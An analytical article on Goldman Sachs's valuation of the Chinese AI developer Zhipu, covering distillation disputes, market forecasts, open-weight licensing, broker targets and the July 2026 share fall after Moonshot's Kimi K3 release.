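A developer whose model writes a lot of real software can learn from whether the code passes its tests and whether programmers keep it. The developer can use these results to build exercises for reinforcement learning, release a better model, attract more programmers and collect more results. Keung's team called this a flywheel. It cited a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that AI now wrote up to 90% of the code at some of China's largest companies, compared with 20–30% in the second half of 2025.

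The team thought such data had already driven the improvement from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, which took about two months. This is hard to verify because, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Zhipu has not disclosed GLM-5.2's training data or the methods specific to it.

Zhipu's business makes the flywheel harder to turn than Anthropic's does. Publishing the weights spreads the model quickly, but Zhipu learns little from most of its users. A bank that installs GLM on its own servers keeps its data there too. When Alibaba's cloud or an American host runs the model, the records of what worked stay with the host or its customer. Keung's team itself estimated that total use of GLM-5.2 was several times the use that passed through Zhipu's own API.

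The large companies behind LatePost's figure may also keep the benefit for themselves, since Alibaba and Tencent train their own models. Goldman expected model developers to compete for the data through coding applications, including Zhipu's ZCode, Tencent's Workbuddy and Alibaba's Qoder. These applications let users choose among many companies' models, so a programmer who runs GLM inside Qoder could well be giving Alibaba data to train its own models.

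### Distillation

Goldman hoped that this data would replace distillation. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For coding agents, the most useful answers show a whole job, including which files the stronger model opened, what it tried and how it recovered from mistakes. The weaker model can learn from a few million good examples what the stronger model's developer found out through expensive experiments.

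Keung's team named distillation, data selection and reinforcement learning among the causes of the recent gains in coding. Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of the report left out distillation but listed the other two.

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports those figures and a later accusation against Alibaba. *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (葉, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba-linked users through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 a day for each account. Anthropic said the users had concentrated on agent reasoning, software engineering and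 long-range planning, the skills customers now paid most for.

Anthropic did not name Zhipu in either case. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September. By then, four of Zhipu's main competitors had faced public accusations, but Zhipu had not. This is mildly reassuring, although Zhipu discloses so little about its training data that outsiders cannot rule distillation out.

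Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The practice is not limited to China. 葉 notes that Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. But Tian's defence of the technique does not address the accusation that the companies obtained their data through fraudulent accounts, which developers do not need when they distil their own large models into smaller ones.

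Investors care more about whether distillation can support a high price than about whether it is fair. A developer that depends on copying will tend to release its model a few months after the one it copies, and better account checks or limits on access could slow it down. If Chinese developers can catch up with Anthropic this way, they can catch up with Zhipu more easily, because they can download GLM-5.2 and collect its answers without an account, as fast as their machines allow. Distillation therefore supports Goldman's claim that Chinese models can get close to the frontier, but weakens its claim that the developers of the best ones can keep charging more.

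### From RMB 35 billion to RMB 879 billion

Keung's team forecast that API and subscription revenue for all Chinese models would rise 25-fold, from RMB 35 billion in 2026 to RMB 879 billion in 2030, or about 124% a year. Daily use would rise from 350 trillion tokens to 4,600 trillion.

Goldman's forecast makes JPMorgan's spring numbers look less strange. JPMorgan expected Zhipu to have RMB 98.8 billion of revenue in 2030, only 11% of the total market Goldman forecasts, which includes sales abroad. An investor who accepts the higher valuations of Zhipu more or less has to expect a market of that size.

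The two growth rates do not match, though. Tokens rise 13-fold between those figures while revenue rises 25-fold. Dividing revenue by use in 2030 gives

$$\frac{\text{RMB } 879 \text{ billion}}{365 \times 4{,}600 \text{ trillion tokens}} \approx \text{RMB } 0.52 \text{ per million tokens}$$

or about 8 US cents. The same sum for 2026 gives RMB 0.27, or 4 cents, so revenue per token would have to double.

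One possible explanation is the starting figure. An earlier Goldman note, reported by AASTOCKS (2026), forecast 350 trillion tokens a day for the end of 2026, and average use over the year would be lower. Keung's team also wrote that tokens would grow 25-fold, which would imply a starting point of about 184 trillion a day. Revenue per token would then stay flat at RMB 0.52. Even flat revenue per token is a strong assumption for an industry with a price war at the low end and a history of rapidly falling costs.

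Both averages are also far below GLM-5.2's 90 cents. Much of the use probably brings in little or no direct revenue. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to official figures, and Goldman attributed about 70% of the country's tokens to ByteDance, mostly through its Doubao chatbot. All the open models together had roughly 30%. Even if token use grows enormously, most of the growth could therefore go to ByteDance, which does not publish its flagship model's weights and whose shares the public cannot buy.

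Much of the expected growth in token use depends on agents, which can use tokens all day without anyone typing. Goldman's American team expected use to grow 24-fold by 2030, with a 55-fold increase from companies' agents and a 12-fold increase from consumers' agents. It forecast a total of 4,000 trillion tokens a day, less than Keung's team expected for Chinese models alone, so the two teams must have been counting different things.

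The move away from token-maxxing may slow this growth. Keung's team cited a study by the software-analytics company Jellyfish in which heavy AI users consumed ten times as many tokens but produced only twice as much. A company that notices this may switch to a cheaper Chinese model, as Goldman hoped, but it may also tell its staff to use fewer tokens.

Goldman saw the biggest upside in markets outside China, particularly those other than the United States. Developers could charge more abroad than at home, and MiniMax already earned 60–70% of its revenue there. Within China, the team expected a few companies to dominate coding, while many would keep competing for cheap agent work.

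### Getting paid for open weights

Goldman cited Alibaba's cloud platform, Bailian, as an example of use that earns Zhipu nothing, because the MIT licence lets it offer GLM-5.2 free of charge. Google's and Amazon's cloud services also offered GLM along with other Chinese models, and Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek for its Copilot assistant. Some companies also build products on the models' weights. The coding start-up Cursor based its model Composer 2 on Kimi, according to Gordon.

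Keung's team concluded that ARR understated what these models could earn. Zhipu was aiming for an ARR of $1 billion by the end of 2026, but most use of its model brought it no revenue. The team expected more developers to follow MiniMax, whose licence requires companies to agree terms, such as a share of revenue, before they use its M-series models commercially.

Licensing is attractive because the developer collects its share without running the machines. Suppose a host sells GLM at $0.90 per million tokens and pays Zhipu 15%. Zhipu gets 13.5 cents, the same gross profit it would make by selling those tokens itself at a 15% margin. If other hosts sold three times as many tokens as Zhipu did, the licence would quadruple its gross profit from the model. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that by 28 July Goldman was describing such fees as "paid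 weights".

Zhipu cannot apply new terms to copies of GLM-5.2 that people already hold under the MIT licence. It can charge only for a later model, which must be clearly better than both GLM-5.2 and whatever DeepSeek is giving away by then. A fee would also put off some of the developers whose enthusiasm made GLM popular. A company that retrains the model and sells it under another name may be hard to catch, especially abroad.

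Alibaba had already published the weights of its smaller Qwen models while keeping its largest and best ones, the Qwen-Max series, closed to earn more from them. If developers can charge more for more capable models, the best Chinese models may not stay open.

### How Goldman picked its winners

Goldman expected the long-term winners to combine large ARR, better margins than their competitors and enough money to last until they made a profit. It summarised this as "ARR scale x gross margin advantage + financial strength". Goldman attached measurements to each part, although the formula can't be calculated literally because it adds income to balance-sheet quality.

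| Quality | What Goldman measured |
|---|---|
| Pricing power | Speed of releasing competitive models; Arena score for text; blended price |
| Cost advantage | Tokens per second from each chip; share of input served from the cache; total and active parameters; estimated gross margin on running the model |
| Financial strength | Cash; net cash as a share of assets; valuation relative to ARR or, for large profitable groups, to earnings |

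It also compared how many tokens each company handled and whether its market share was growing.

ARR depends on both price and volume, so a company can reach the same figure by charging more or by selling more tokens. At $0.90 per million tokens, an ARR of $1 billion takes about 3 trillion tokens a day, which is under 1% of Goldman's forecast for Chinese use at the end of 2026. At $0.20, it takes nearly 14 trillion. Goldman favoured both approaches, associating GLM-5.2 with the high-price one and MiniMax M3 with the low-price one.

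Cached input matters more to margins than its low price suggests. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and the model's developer can reuse its earlier computation instead of repeating it. Zhipu charges 19% of the normal input price for these cached tokens, although they cost almost nothing to serve. DeepSeek charges 2%, according to Wallstreetcn, so it passes far more of the saving on to its customers.

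Goldman saw Zhipu and DeepSeek as the strongest companies in text models, and Wallstreetcn reports that both stood out for pricing power and cost advantage. This fits Zhipu, which had the leading open model, had released three versions in about four months and charged several times as much as DeepSeek for a model less than half the size. DeepSeek is a more surprising choice for pricing power, since V4 Pro was the cheapest flagship model in Goldman's list a week later. Its low costs and large volume probably counted for more. Naming DeepSeek as one of the two likely winners also fits a little awkwardly with a thesis about moving on from DeepSeek's moment.

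ByteDance led in models that handle images, sound and video. Its video generator, Seedance, reportedly had an ARR above $2 billion and a gross margin of about 70%, far better than any of the text models. Demand for video generation exceeded the available computing power, and fewer companies competed in that market. The report's best evidence for Chinese pricing power therefore came from video rather than from the text models the thesis was named after.

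Some of the measurements are circular. Goldman counted a high price as a sign of pricing power, but it may only mean that a company has not yet had to cut it. Valuation is an even odder measure of financial strength, because a high share price strengthens a company, as Zhipu's placement had just shown, only while investors stay enthusiastic. Goldman also treated MiniMax's low valuation, 13 times the ARR Goldman expected at the end of 2026, as a reason to buy the shares.

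Release speed is a sensible measure, but rapid releases also mean the ranking could change quickly. Moonshot, which was not among the three leaders, released Kimi K3 a week later.

### The risks Goldman listed

Keung's team considered politics on both sides the main threat to its forecasts. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Such limits could keep foreign developers from getting the next version, but not from using weights they have already downloaded. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's account of Shanghai's annual AI conference in July, says the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models.

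Western governments might restrict Chinese models too. Goldman compared this possibility with the case of TikTok, whose fast growth led to rules about where companies could store and process data. If American cloud companies hosted the models, customers' data would never go to China, which would answer part of that concern. American hosting would not help if Washington objected to the models themselves, and Gordon reports that Congress was already questioning Airbnb and Cursor about their use of them. The team also listed measures against distillation, and further American blacklisting of Chinese companies, which could then lose suppliers and investors. It thought blacklisting might help China in the long run by pushing it to make more of its own chips and software.

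Goldman also listed competitive threats. Small language models might take over simple work at even lower cost, and a new kind of model design might make current ones obsolete. Goldman expected well-funded companies at the low end of the market to keep selling tokens at or below cost through the second half of the year.

The remaining risk was access to the best chips for training, which Chinese developers often rent abroad. Goldman was encouraged by LongCat 2.0 because Meituan had trained it entirely on 50,000 Chinese chips. The people Asia Society spoke to in Shanghai were less hopeful. They said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that developers still trained frontier models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, through partners outside China.

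## How Goldman Sachs valued Zhipu at $110 billion

Goldman's $110 billion was a forecast of what the whole of Zhipu would be worth in about a year. Keung's team began covering the stock with a 12-month price target of HK$1,880 a share and a Neutral rating, as Now財經台's *【大行報告】高盛首予智譜目標價 睇1880元* reports. Counting the new shares from the placement, Zhipu had 465.62 million shares, and a US dollar bought about HK$7.84:

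$$\frac{465.62 \text{ million} \times 1{,}880}{7.84} \approx \text{US\$}112 \text{ billion}$$

Goldman presumably rounded this down. (Without the placement the sum comes to $107 billion, which also rounds to $110 billion.)

Goldman's target was about 7.5% below the previous day's close of roughly HK$2,030, so it expected Zhipu's shares to fall over the year.

### The Neutral rating and the fall on 10 July

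Zhipu's shares fell as much as 9.7% in early trading on 10 July, to about HK$1,836. By 9:33, three minutes after the market opened, they had recovered to HK$1,929, still down 5.1%, according to 中财网's *智谱港股一度大跌9.7% 高盛称其12个月估值已达合理水平* (2026).

Goldman's rating probably contributed to the fall, but there were other possible causes. The shares had gained 26% in two days, which gave holders a reason to sell. MiniMax fell nearly 8% at one point that morning after announcing plans to raise money of its own. Now財經台 also reported that AI shares were under pressure while the Hang Seng Index was up more than 300 points.

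Keung's team rated the stock Neutral because it thought the price already reflected Zhipu's strong competitive position. The shares had risen about 1,600% since the listing. Goldman was concerned about the free float, which was still a single-digit percentage of the company, and the pre-listing investors could start selling in January 2027.

Neutral was arguably a generous rating. An investor who wants a 12% annual return should pay at most HK$1,679 for a share that will be worth HK$1,880 in a year, and the market price was 21% above that limit. But Goldman's ratings are relative, so a target slightly below the market price does not automatically mean Sell.

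### How much cash $110 billion requires

Goldman probably used a discounted cash flow calculation to set the target. In October it described its new target as a revision of an earlier one based on that method, according to 中金在线's *高盛：将智谱(02513)评级上调至“买入” 目标价1560港元* (2026).

The July press coverage gave the target but not the discount rate, terminal growth rate, forecast horizon, sales or margins behind it. The rates that the press did report date from November, when Goldman used a discount rate of 12% and a terminal growth rate of 2%, according to 中金在线's *高盛：维持智谱(02513)“买入”评级 目标价1,560港元* (2026). The illustration below uses those November rates, and Goldman's July model may have been quite different.

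Suppose Zhipu is worth $110 billion in mid-2026 and pays out no cash before the end of 2030. For investors to earn 12% a year, its value must grow for four and a half years:

$$110 \times 1.12^{4.5} \approx \$183 \text{ billion}$$

If cash then grows by 2% a year forever, the value at the end of 2030 equals the next year's free cash flow divided by the gap between the two rates. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its costs, taxes and investment. The amount needed in 2031 is therefore

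$$183 \times (0.12 - 0.02) \approx \$18 \text{ billion}$$

In August, Goldman estimated that the entire Chinese model industry would lose money until 2030, then make an operating profit of $23 billion that year, an 18% margin, Wallstreetcn reports. In this illustration, Zhipu alone would need cash equal to about 80% of that profit. The comparison is rough because operating profit is measured before tax, which makes Zhipu's task harder than it looks, and because the industry's profit should be larger in 2031 than in 2030, which makes the task easier.

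The valuation depends heavily on the discount rate. The first and last rows of this table use the rates that CICC applied to Zhipu in February and JPMorgan applied in April.

| Discount rate | Value needed at end of 2030 | Free cash flow needed in 2031 | Share of the industry's $23 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $149 billion | $7.5 billion | 32% |
| 10% | $169 billion | $13.5 billion | 59% |
| 12% | $183 billion | $18.3 billion | 80% |
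| 15% | $206 billion | $26.8 billion | 117% |

Starting the calculation in mid-2027, the date of Goldman's target, lowers the 12% figure to about $16 billion.

KGI's July forecasts imply free cash flow of RMB 5.7 billion (about $0.8 billion) in 2030, far below any of these amounts. KGI also expected Zhipu's staff to receive RMB 5.7 billion of their pay in shares that year, so paying that amount in cash instead would leave no free cash flow.

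The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that Zhipu's growth drops to 2% right after 2030. Goldman looked further ahead, assuming in October that Zhipu would take 22% of Chinese model developers' revenue in 2030 and reach an adjusted operating margin of 26% by 2035. In July, Goldman forecast industry revenue of RMB 879 billion, or about $129 billion, in 2030, so a 22% share would be $28 billion.

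A second illustration starts from that $28 billion and assumes that Zhipu has the industry's 18% margin in 2030, that the margin rises evenly to 26% in 2035, and that all operating profit turns into cash. At the November rates, revenue would have to grow about 25% a year from 2030 to 2035, reaching $87 billion, to justify a valuation of $110 billion today. Tax at 25% would raise the required growth to about 33% a year. Both versions ignore the losses before 2030, and in the untaxed one about 72% of the value comes from the years after 2035.

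Such growth is possible in a new industry, but small changes in the assumptions greatly change the valuation. Goldman's October estimates ranged from $32 billion, if Zhipu took 14% of the industry's revenue in 2030, to $157 billion, if it took 33%.

### Eighty times recurring revenue

Goldman also called Zhipu's valuation reasonable compared with AI developers around the world whose ARR was growing at a similar rate. It put the valuation at 80 times the ARR it expected for 2026 and 40 times the figure for 2027. At $110 billion, those multiples imply ARR of about $1.4 billion in 2026 and $2.8 billion in 2027. If Goldman used the market price instead of its target, the figures are nearer $1.5 billion and $3 billion.

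At the time, Zhipu's own goal was to reach $1 billion in ARR by the end of 2026, so $110 billion was 110 times that target. Goldman's lower multiple of 80 assumed that Zhipu would beat the target by roughly 40–50%.

The largest American developers had much lower multiples. In July KGI put OpenAI at 34 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 20.5 times. At Anthropic's multiple, Zhipu would need ARR of $5.4 billion to be worth $110 billion, about twice what Goldman seems to have expected for 2027.

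Goldman could answer that Anthropic was by then a much bigger company, and that Zhipu should be compared with Anthropic when it was the same size. KGI's figures partly support this. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $47 billion in May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. Someone who had paid 80 times revenue at the end of 2024, valuing the company at $80 billion, would have made about 12 times their money in 17 months (ignoring later share issues). That multiple looks cheap in hindsight because Anthropic became one of the fastest-growing companies ever. Most companies with $1 billion of revenue do not reach $47 billion, and investors in Zhipu could not know whether it would.

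### MiniMax at 13 times

In the same report, Goldman repeated its Buy rating on MiniMax, with a price target of HK$860. MiniMax's shares traded at 13 times the ARR Goldman expected for the end of 2026. According to Langer's extracts, Goldman reasoned that the possible gain outweighed the risk because other developers at a similar stage had multiples several times higher.

MiniMax was worth HK$114 billion (about $14.5 billion) on 8 July. At 13 times ARR, that implies expected ARR of $1.1 billion. On that estimate, Goldman expected Zhipu's ARR to be a quarter to a third higher than MiniMax's, while the stock market valued Zhipu at about eight times as much.

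Goldman thought Zhipu deserved a higher multiple than MiniMax because it led in text models and had more pricing power, but it did not try to justify the whole gap. At HK$860, MiniMax would be worth about $33 billion, or 29 times that ARR, if its share count had not changed much since February. An investor who agreed with Goldman about both companies would have bought MiniMax rather than Zhipu.

MiniMax's history also shows that a careful valuation offers little protection. When Goldman began covering the company on 23 February, it rated the shares Neutral with a target of HK$1,018, again based on a discounted cash flow calculation. The target valued MiniMax at $38.9 billion, with an optimistic case of $66 billion and a pessimistic one of $16 billion, according to Longport. By 8 July the market value had fallen below the pessimistic case. Goldman had lowered its target by 16%, but the share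 price had fallen much more, so it raised its rating to Buy.

The gap between Zhipu and MiniMax also narrowed. By October, after Zhipu's shares had fallen a long way, Goldman put Zhipu at 12 times expected year-end ARR and MiniMax at 9 times.

### Other brokers' targets and methods

Goldman's target was typical for July. The targets that 12 brokers published after GLM-5.2, as collected by KGI, averaged HK$1,784 and ranged from HK$545 (Aletheia Capital) to HK$2,300 (Haitong). Eight brokers recommended buying, three were neutral and only Aletheia recommended selling. Goldman stood out mostly because it described the company very favourably but gave only lukewarm advice on the shares.

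Many of these targets had risen quickly. Macquarie's rose 77% in six weeks, from HK$1,221.40 on 15 June to HK$2,157 in KGI's list. Longport's *UBS Rates KNOWLEDGE ATLAS* reports that UBS began in April with a target of HK$1,160, calling Zhipu the "China version of Anthropic" and citing ARR that had grown 6.4 times in four months. UBS's July target was HK$2,200. GLM-5.2 gave analysts good reason to raise their forecasts, but the speed of Macquarie's increase suggests that they were also raising targets because the share price had risen.

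The brokers' methods had little in common.

| Broker and month | Method or main measure | Rating | Target (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICC, February | 40 times 2028 sales, discounted at 7% a year | Outperform | 688 |
| JPMorgan, April | 30 times 2030 profit, discounted at 15% a year | Buy | 950 |
| CLSA, June | Considered 57 times 2027 sales too high | Hold | 1,500 |
| Goldman Sachs, July | Probably discounted cash flow, compared with ARR multiples | Neutral | 1,880 |
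| KGI, July | 128 times 2026 sales | None given | 1,784 |
| Jefferies, September | Cloud business at 30 times 2026 ARR, plus the other business | Hold | 1,184 |

CICC's calculation is the easiest to follow. It forecast 2028 revenue of RMB 7.67 billion and applied a multiple chosen by comparison with leading foreign developers, according to GMT8 Press' *CICC*. (The English text gives RMB 76.7 billion, but its figure for 2025 is also ten times Zhipu's actual revenue, so this is a translation error.) Discounting for two years gives

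$$\frac{40 \times 7.67}{1.07^2} \approx \text{RMB } 268 \text{ billion}$$

or roughly HK$680–690 a share. Using JPMorgan's 15% would lower the result by only 13%, because the discounting covers just two years. The multiple of 40 does most of the work, and it assumes that investors will still be paying that much for each unit of Zhipu's sales in 2028.

Brokers also disagreed on whether to buy the stock. Guolian Minsheng, which recommended it, put it at 85 times 2027 sales at the close on 17 June, GMT8 Press reports. CLSA put it at 57 times a day later, so it probably expected about 50% more revenue than Guolian Minsheng did, yet it considered the shares expensive and advised clients only to hold, according to 中金在线's *里昂：首予智谱(02513)“持有”评级 目标价1,500港元* (2026).

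Revenue forecasts for 2030 varied even more. KGI expected RMB 28.7 billion and JPMorgan's spring forecast was RMB 98.8 billion. The market share Goldman forecast for Zhipu in October would give about RMB 193 billion if its July forecast for the industry still held. KGI's revenue forecast is less than a sixth of the figure derived from Goldman's forecasts, but its fair value of HK$1,784 is only 5% below Goldman's target.

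KGI's fair value for Zhipu is the average of the 12 brokers' targets, which works out to 128 times sales. To support that multiple, KGI divided it by Zhipu's expected growth of 333% a year between 2025 and 2027. The result was about 0.4, compared with an average of 0.5 for other listed Chinese AI companies. By that measure, almost any price looks reasonable for a company that starts from very low sales. KGI's valuation therefore adds no independent evidence that Zhipu was worth $110 billion.

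### For and against ARR multiples

Goldman compared independent developers by ARR because none of them made a profit. ARR is also based on the latest month's sales, which are known, while a discounted cash flow calculation requires guesses about margins in 2035. Goldman thought Zhipu's latest sales understated its potential.

But an ARR multiple depends on the same guesses about growth and margins, without stating them. Paying 80 times ARR makes sense only if revenue grows enormously and eventually produces a good margin. Taking the multiple from other AI companies also repeats any mistake investors have made in valuing them. Dolphin Research had thought that investors were paying for the scarcity of intelligent models, but when Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion, Dolphin wrote in *Zhipu Take* (2026) that scarcity alone was "clearly not sufficient to explain the move".

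ARR is also a weaker guide for Zhipu than for a company that sells yearly subscriptions, because Zhipu recognised 89.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 at a single point in time instead of spreading it over a contract. ARR also depends on the period used to calculate it. At the end of August, Zhipu's ARR was $1.6 billion based on the latest month and $2 billion based on the latest week, so $110 billion was either 69 or 55 times ARR. Both ARR figures were above what Goldman's July multiple implied for the end of the year, so Goldman had been too cautious about growth.

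Jefferies doubted in September that this revenue would last. It said that a few customers accounted for much of the business and could switch cheaply, that computing supply was growing unevenly, and that August had been an unusually strong month, according to Now財經台. Zhipu's own figures are consistent with the concern about customer concentration. Since the start of the year, daily use by its ten largest customers had risen 98-fold, while total use had risen just over 40-fold.

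The most serious weakness of valuing companies on ARR is that it ignores gross margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Goldman estimated this at 10–20% for the best Chinese text models. At 15%, Zhipu's valuation of 80 times ARR was 533 times gross profit. If MiniMax still had the 40% margin Goldman had estimated for its text API in April, and earned it on all its revenue, its valuation of 13 times ARR was about 33 times gross profit. On these assumptions, Zhipu was about 16 times as expensive as MiniMax relative to gross profit, compared with about six times relative to ARR.

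Training costs come on top of that. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman expected China's AI industry to spend $4 billion on training models and $7 billion on running them in 2026, and to earn about $5 billion from APIs and subscriptions. A higher ARR helps shareholders only if each extra sale leaves some money for training the next model after covering the cost of running the current one.

A multiple can also change faster than the business. In September, Jefferies raised its forecasts of Zhipu's 2026–2029 revenue by 37% to 119%. It still cut its price target by 9%, because it lowered the multiple for the cloud business from 50 to 30 times ARR to bring it closer to foreign companies' multiples.

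## The July 2026 technology rout and the launch of Kimi K3

Zhipu's shares lost almost a quarter of their value between 9 and 16 July 2026, then fell another 42% in two trading days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. They held steady only on Monday 13 July, a bad day for AI shares in Hong Kong and mainland China, and some of the press took this as a sign of strength.

### The rout, 8 to 16 July

The selling began in South Korea, where makers of memory chips for AI computers had driven the stock market to a record in June. The KOSPI, the country's main index, fell 5.35% on 8 July. It weakened again the next day and at one point stood more than 20% below its record, 金融界 reports. Samsung's shares fell even though the company had just announced a 19-fold rise in quarterly profit. Investors seemed to doubt that AI spending would last.

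Zhipu rose 13% on 8 July and about 11% on 9 July. Some of the money leaving Korea may have gone into Chinese AI shares, as Goldman's Louis Mille was advising. The table shows what came next. The figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Zhipu's close (HK$) | MiniMax's close (HK$) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | about 2,030 | | Zhipu announces its placement; MiniMax's lock-up ends |
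| 10 July | about 1,645 | about 268 | Goldman's Neutral rating on Zhipu |
| 13 July | 1,645 | 222.80 | Chip companies lead losses; Zhipu's placement closes |
| 16 July | 1,548 | about 256 | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 after the close |
| 17 July | 1,107 | 216 | New lows in Hong Kong and mainland China |
| 20 July | 890.50 | 193.10 | First trading day after reports of Moonshot's listing plans |

*China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Zhipu closed "almost flat" at HK$1,645 on Monday 13 July, while chip designers, equipment makers and materials suppliers fell. Friday's close must also have been near HK$1,645, which means Zhipu had lost about 19% on Friday alone, one of its worst days since the listing.

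Zhipu looked stronger than it was that Monday because MiniMax fell 17%, to its lowest close since January. The lock-up on about half of MiniMax's shares had expired on 9 July, and the company was raising HK$16 billion by selling bonds and new shares, with the shares priced at HK$268 each. By Thursday MiniMax had recovered much of Monday's loss and Zhipu had slipped, leaving Zhipu down about 6% and MiniMax about 5% over the four trading days.

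### Tang Jie's letter

Jiang linked Zhipu's steadiness to the letter that co-founder Tang Jie sent to staff on Saturday 11 July. In it, Tang put artificial general intelligence ahead of quick profits for the next two years. 虎嗅网's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026) describes the four parts of the accompanying research programme, "Touch High": long tasks, systems of agents that run themselves, models that carry out all of their own training, and safety.

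The letter's plans had commercial potential, although it sounded indifferent to money. Companies already paid for coding agents that could work for hours, and Touch High aimed to develop agents that could break a large goal into thousands of smaller jobs. Tang could also cite Zhipu's decision, after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, that chatbots offered little more to discover. The company concentrated instead on coding and reasoning, and this work later brought in most of its growth. Still, the letter fitted awkwardly with the placement announcement of two days earlier, which had listed large-scale commercialisation as one reason for raising the money.

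The letter is a weak explanation for what happened on 13 July. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had made much the same promise the week before and had given up his salary until the company reached artificial general intelligence, but MiniMax's shares still fell 17%.

Friday's 19% fall is a better explanation than the letter, because investors who were nervous about Zhipu had just had a chance to sell. The placement also closed on Monday, giving the company HK$31.4 billion, and professional investors had agreed only days earlier to pay HK$1,588 a share. The day's selling was concentrated in companies that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, whereas Zhipu buys computing power. Any of these factors could have steadied the price without the letter.

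### What Moonshot released

Moonshot is a Beijing start-up whose founder, Yang Zhilin, studied under Tang at Tsinghua University and co-wrote some of the early GLM papers, according to Tech星球's *唐杰杨植麟师徒对决* (2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July in the US, which was early Friday in China, so Hong Kong investors could first react on Friday morning.

K3 competed directly with GLM-5.2. Both models accept a million tokens and are meant for long programming jobs, but K3 can also handle images.

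| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 744 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | about 50 billion | about 40 billion |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 51 |
| Code Arena, front-end web development | 1,679 | 1,593–1,595 |
| DeepSWE programming test | 67.5% | 46.2% |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $3 and $15 | $1.40 and $4.40 |
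| Blended price per million tokens | $2.30 | $0.90 |
| Cost per task | about $0.94 | $0.46 |

K3 took first place on Code Arena's front-end list, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Reports of GLM-5.2's June rating differ by two points, but if either figure still held, voters would prefer K3's web pages to GLM-5.2's in about 62% of direct comparisons. Across all tests, K3 finished behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently ahead of the older American models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). GLM-5.2 had trailed both on the Intelligence Index.

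Like GLM-5.2, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so it uses less than 2% of its parameters at a time. It also saves memory on long texts. An ordinary model stores an entry for every earlier token and consults those entries as it writes. Some of K3's layers instead keep a running memory and correct it only when new text contains something the memory does not already account for. Moonshot reports that this cuts the storage needed for earlier tokens by 75%.

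Dolphin Research's *Kimi's K3 Moment* (2026) calculates that the weights themselves still take up more than 1.5 terabytes. That is too much for a standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which has 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. A bank that could just about host GLM-5.2 would need a much bigger system for K3.

Moonshot could not meet demand either. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

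K3's benchmark scores warrant the same caution as GLM-5.2's. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged that the model was probably weaker in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot reported every score at maximum effort. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. But investors could hardly ignore K3's scores, because they had relied on the same leaderboards when they bought Zhipu in June.

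### The falls of 17 and 20 July

On Friday 17 July, Zhipu's shares were down 23% at HK$1,186 about an hour before the close, the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported. They closed down 28.5% at HK$1,107, only HK$10 above their price on the last trading day before GLM-5.2 came out. The day's fall cut the company's market value by HK$205 billion.

On Monday the shares fell another 19.6%, to HK$890.50. That was 70% below their June peak and less than half the HK$1,880 target Goldman had set ten days earlier.

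The investors in the placement received their shares on 13 July and were already losing money by the close on Thursday, before K3 launched. 杨's *314亿配售后七天浮亏44%* puts their loss by Monday at 43.9%, which left their HK$31.4 billion of shares worth HK$17.6 billion. Zhipu itself came out well because it had sold the shares before the fall and kept the money.

On 16 July several Chinese media outlets reported that Zhipu's ARR had reached $1 billion, the company's target for the end of the year and four times the figure its managers had given for the API business in March. The news did not stop the fall in its share price. One reason may be that the figure came from unnamed sources, as *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (张, 2026) points out. Another may be that ARR is based on what customers are paying now, and K3 raised doubts about what they would pay next year.

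### Why Zhipu fell further than the market

Some of Friday's fall was part of a wider market decline. 孙 reports that the main indices in Hong Kong and mainland China reached new lows for the period, and that shares in AI computing, semiconductors and memory chips fell hardest. The Shanghai Composite lost 3.05% and Tokyo's Nikkei 4.03%. Dolphin Research blames geopolitical tension and a rise in South Korean interest rates, which pushed investors who had bought with borrowed money to sell.

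The wider market's fall leaves most of Zhipu's loss unexplained. A share that moved three times as much as the Shanghai index would have fallen about 9% on Friday, a third of what Zhipu lost. K3 may also have caused part of the wider fall, since it revived the fear from January 2025 that good models might need fewer expensive chips. If so, the two explanations partly overlap.

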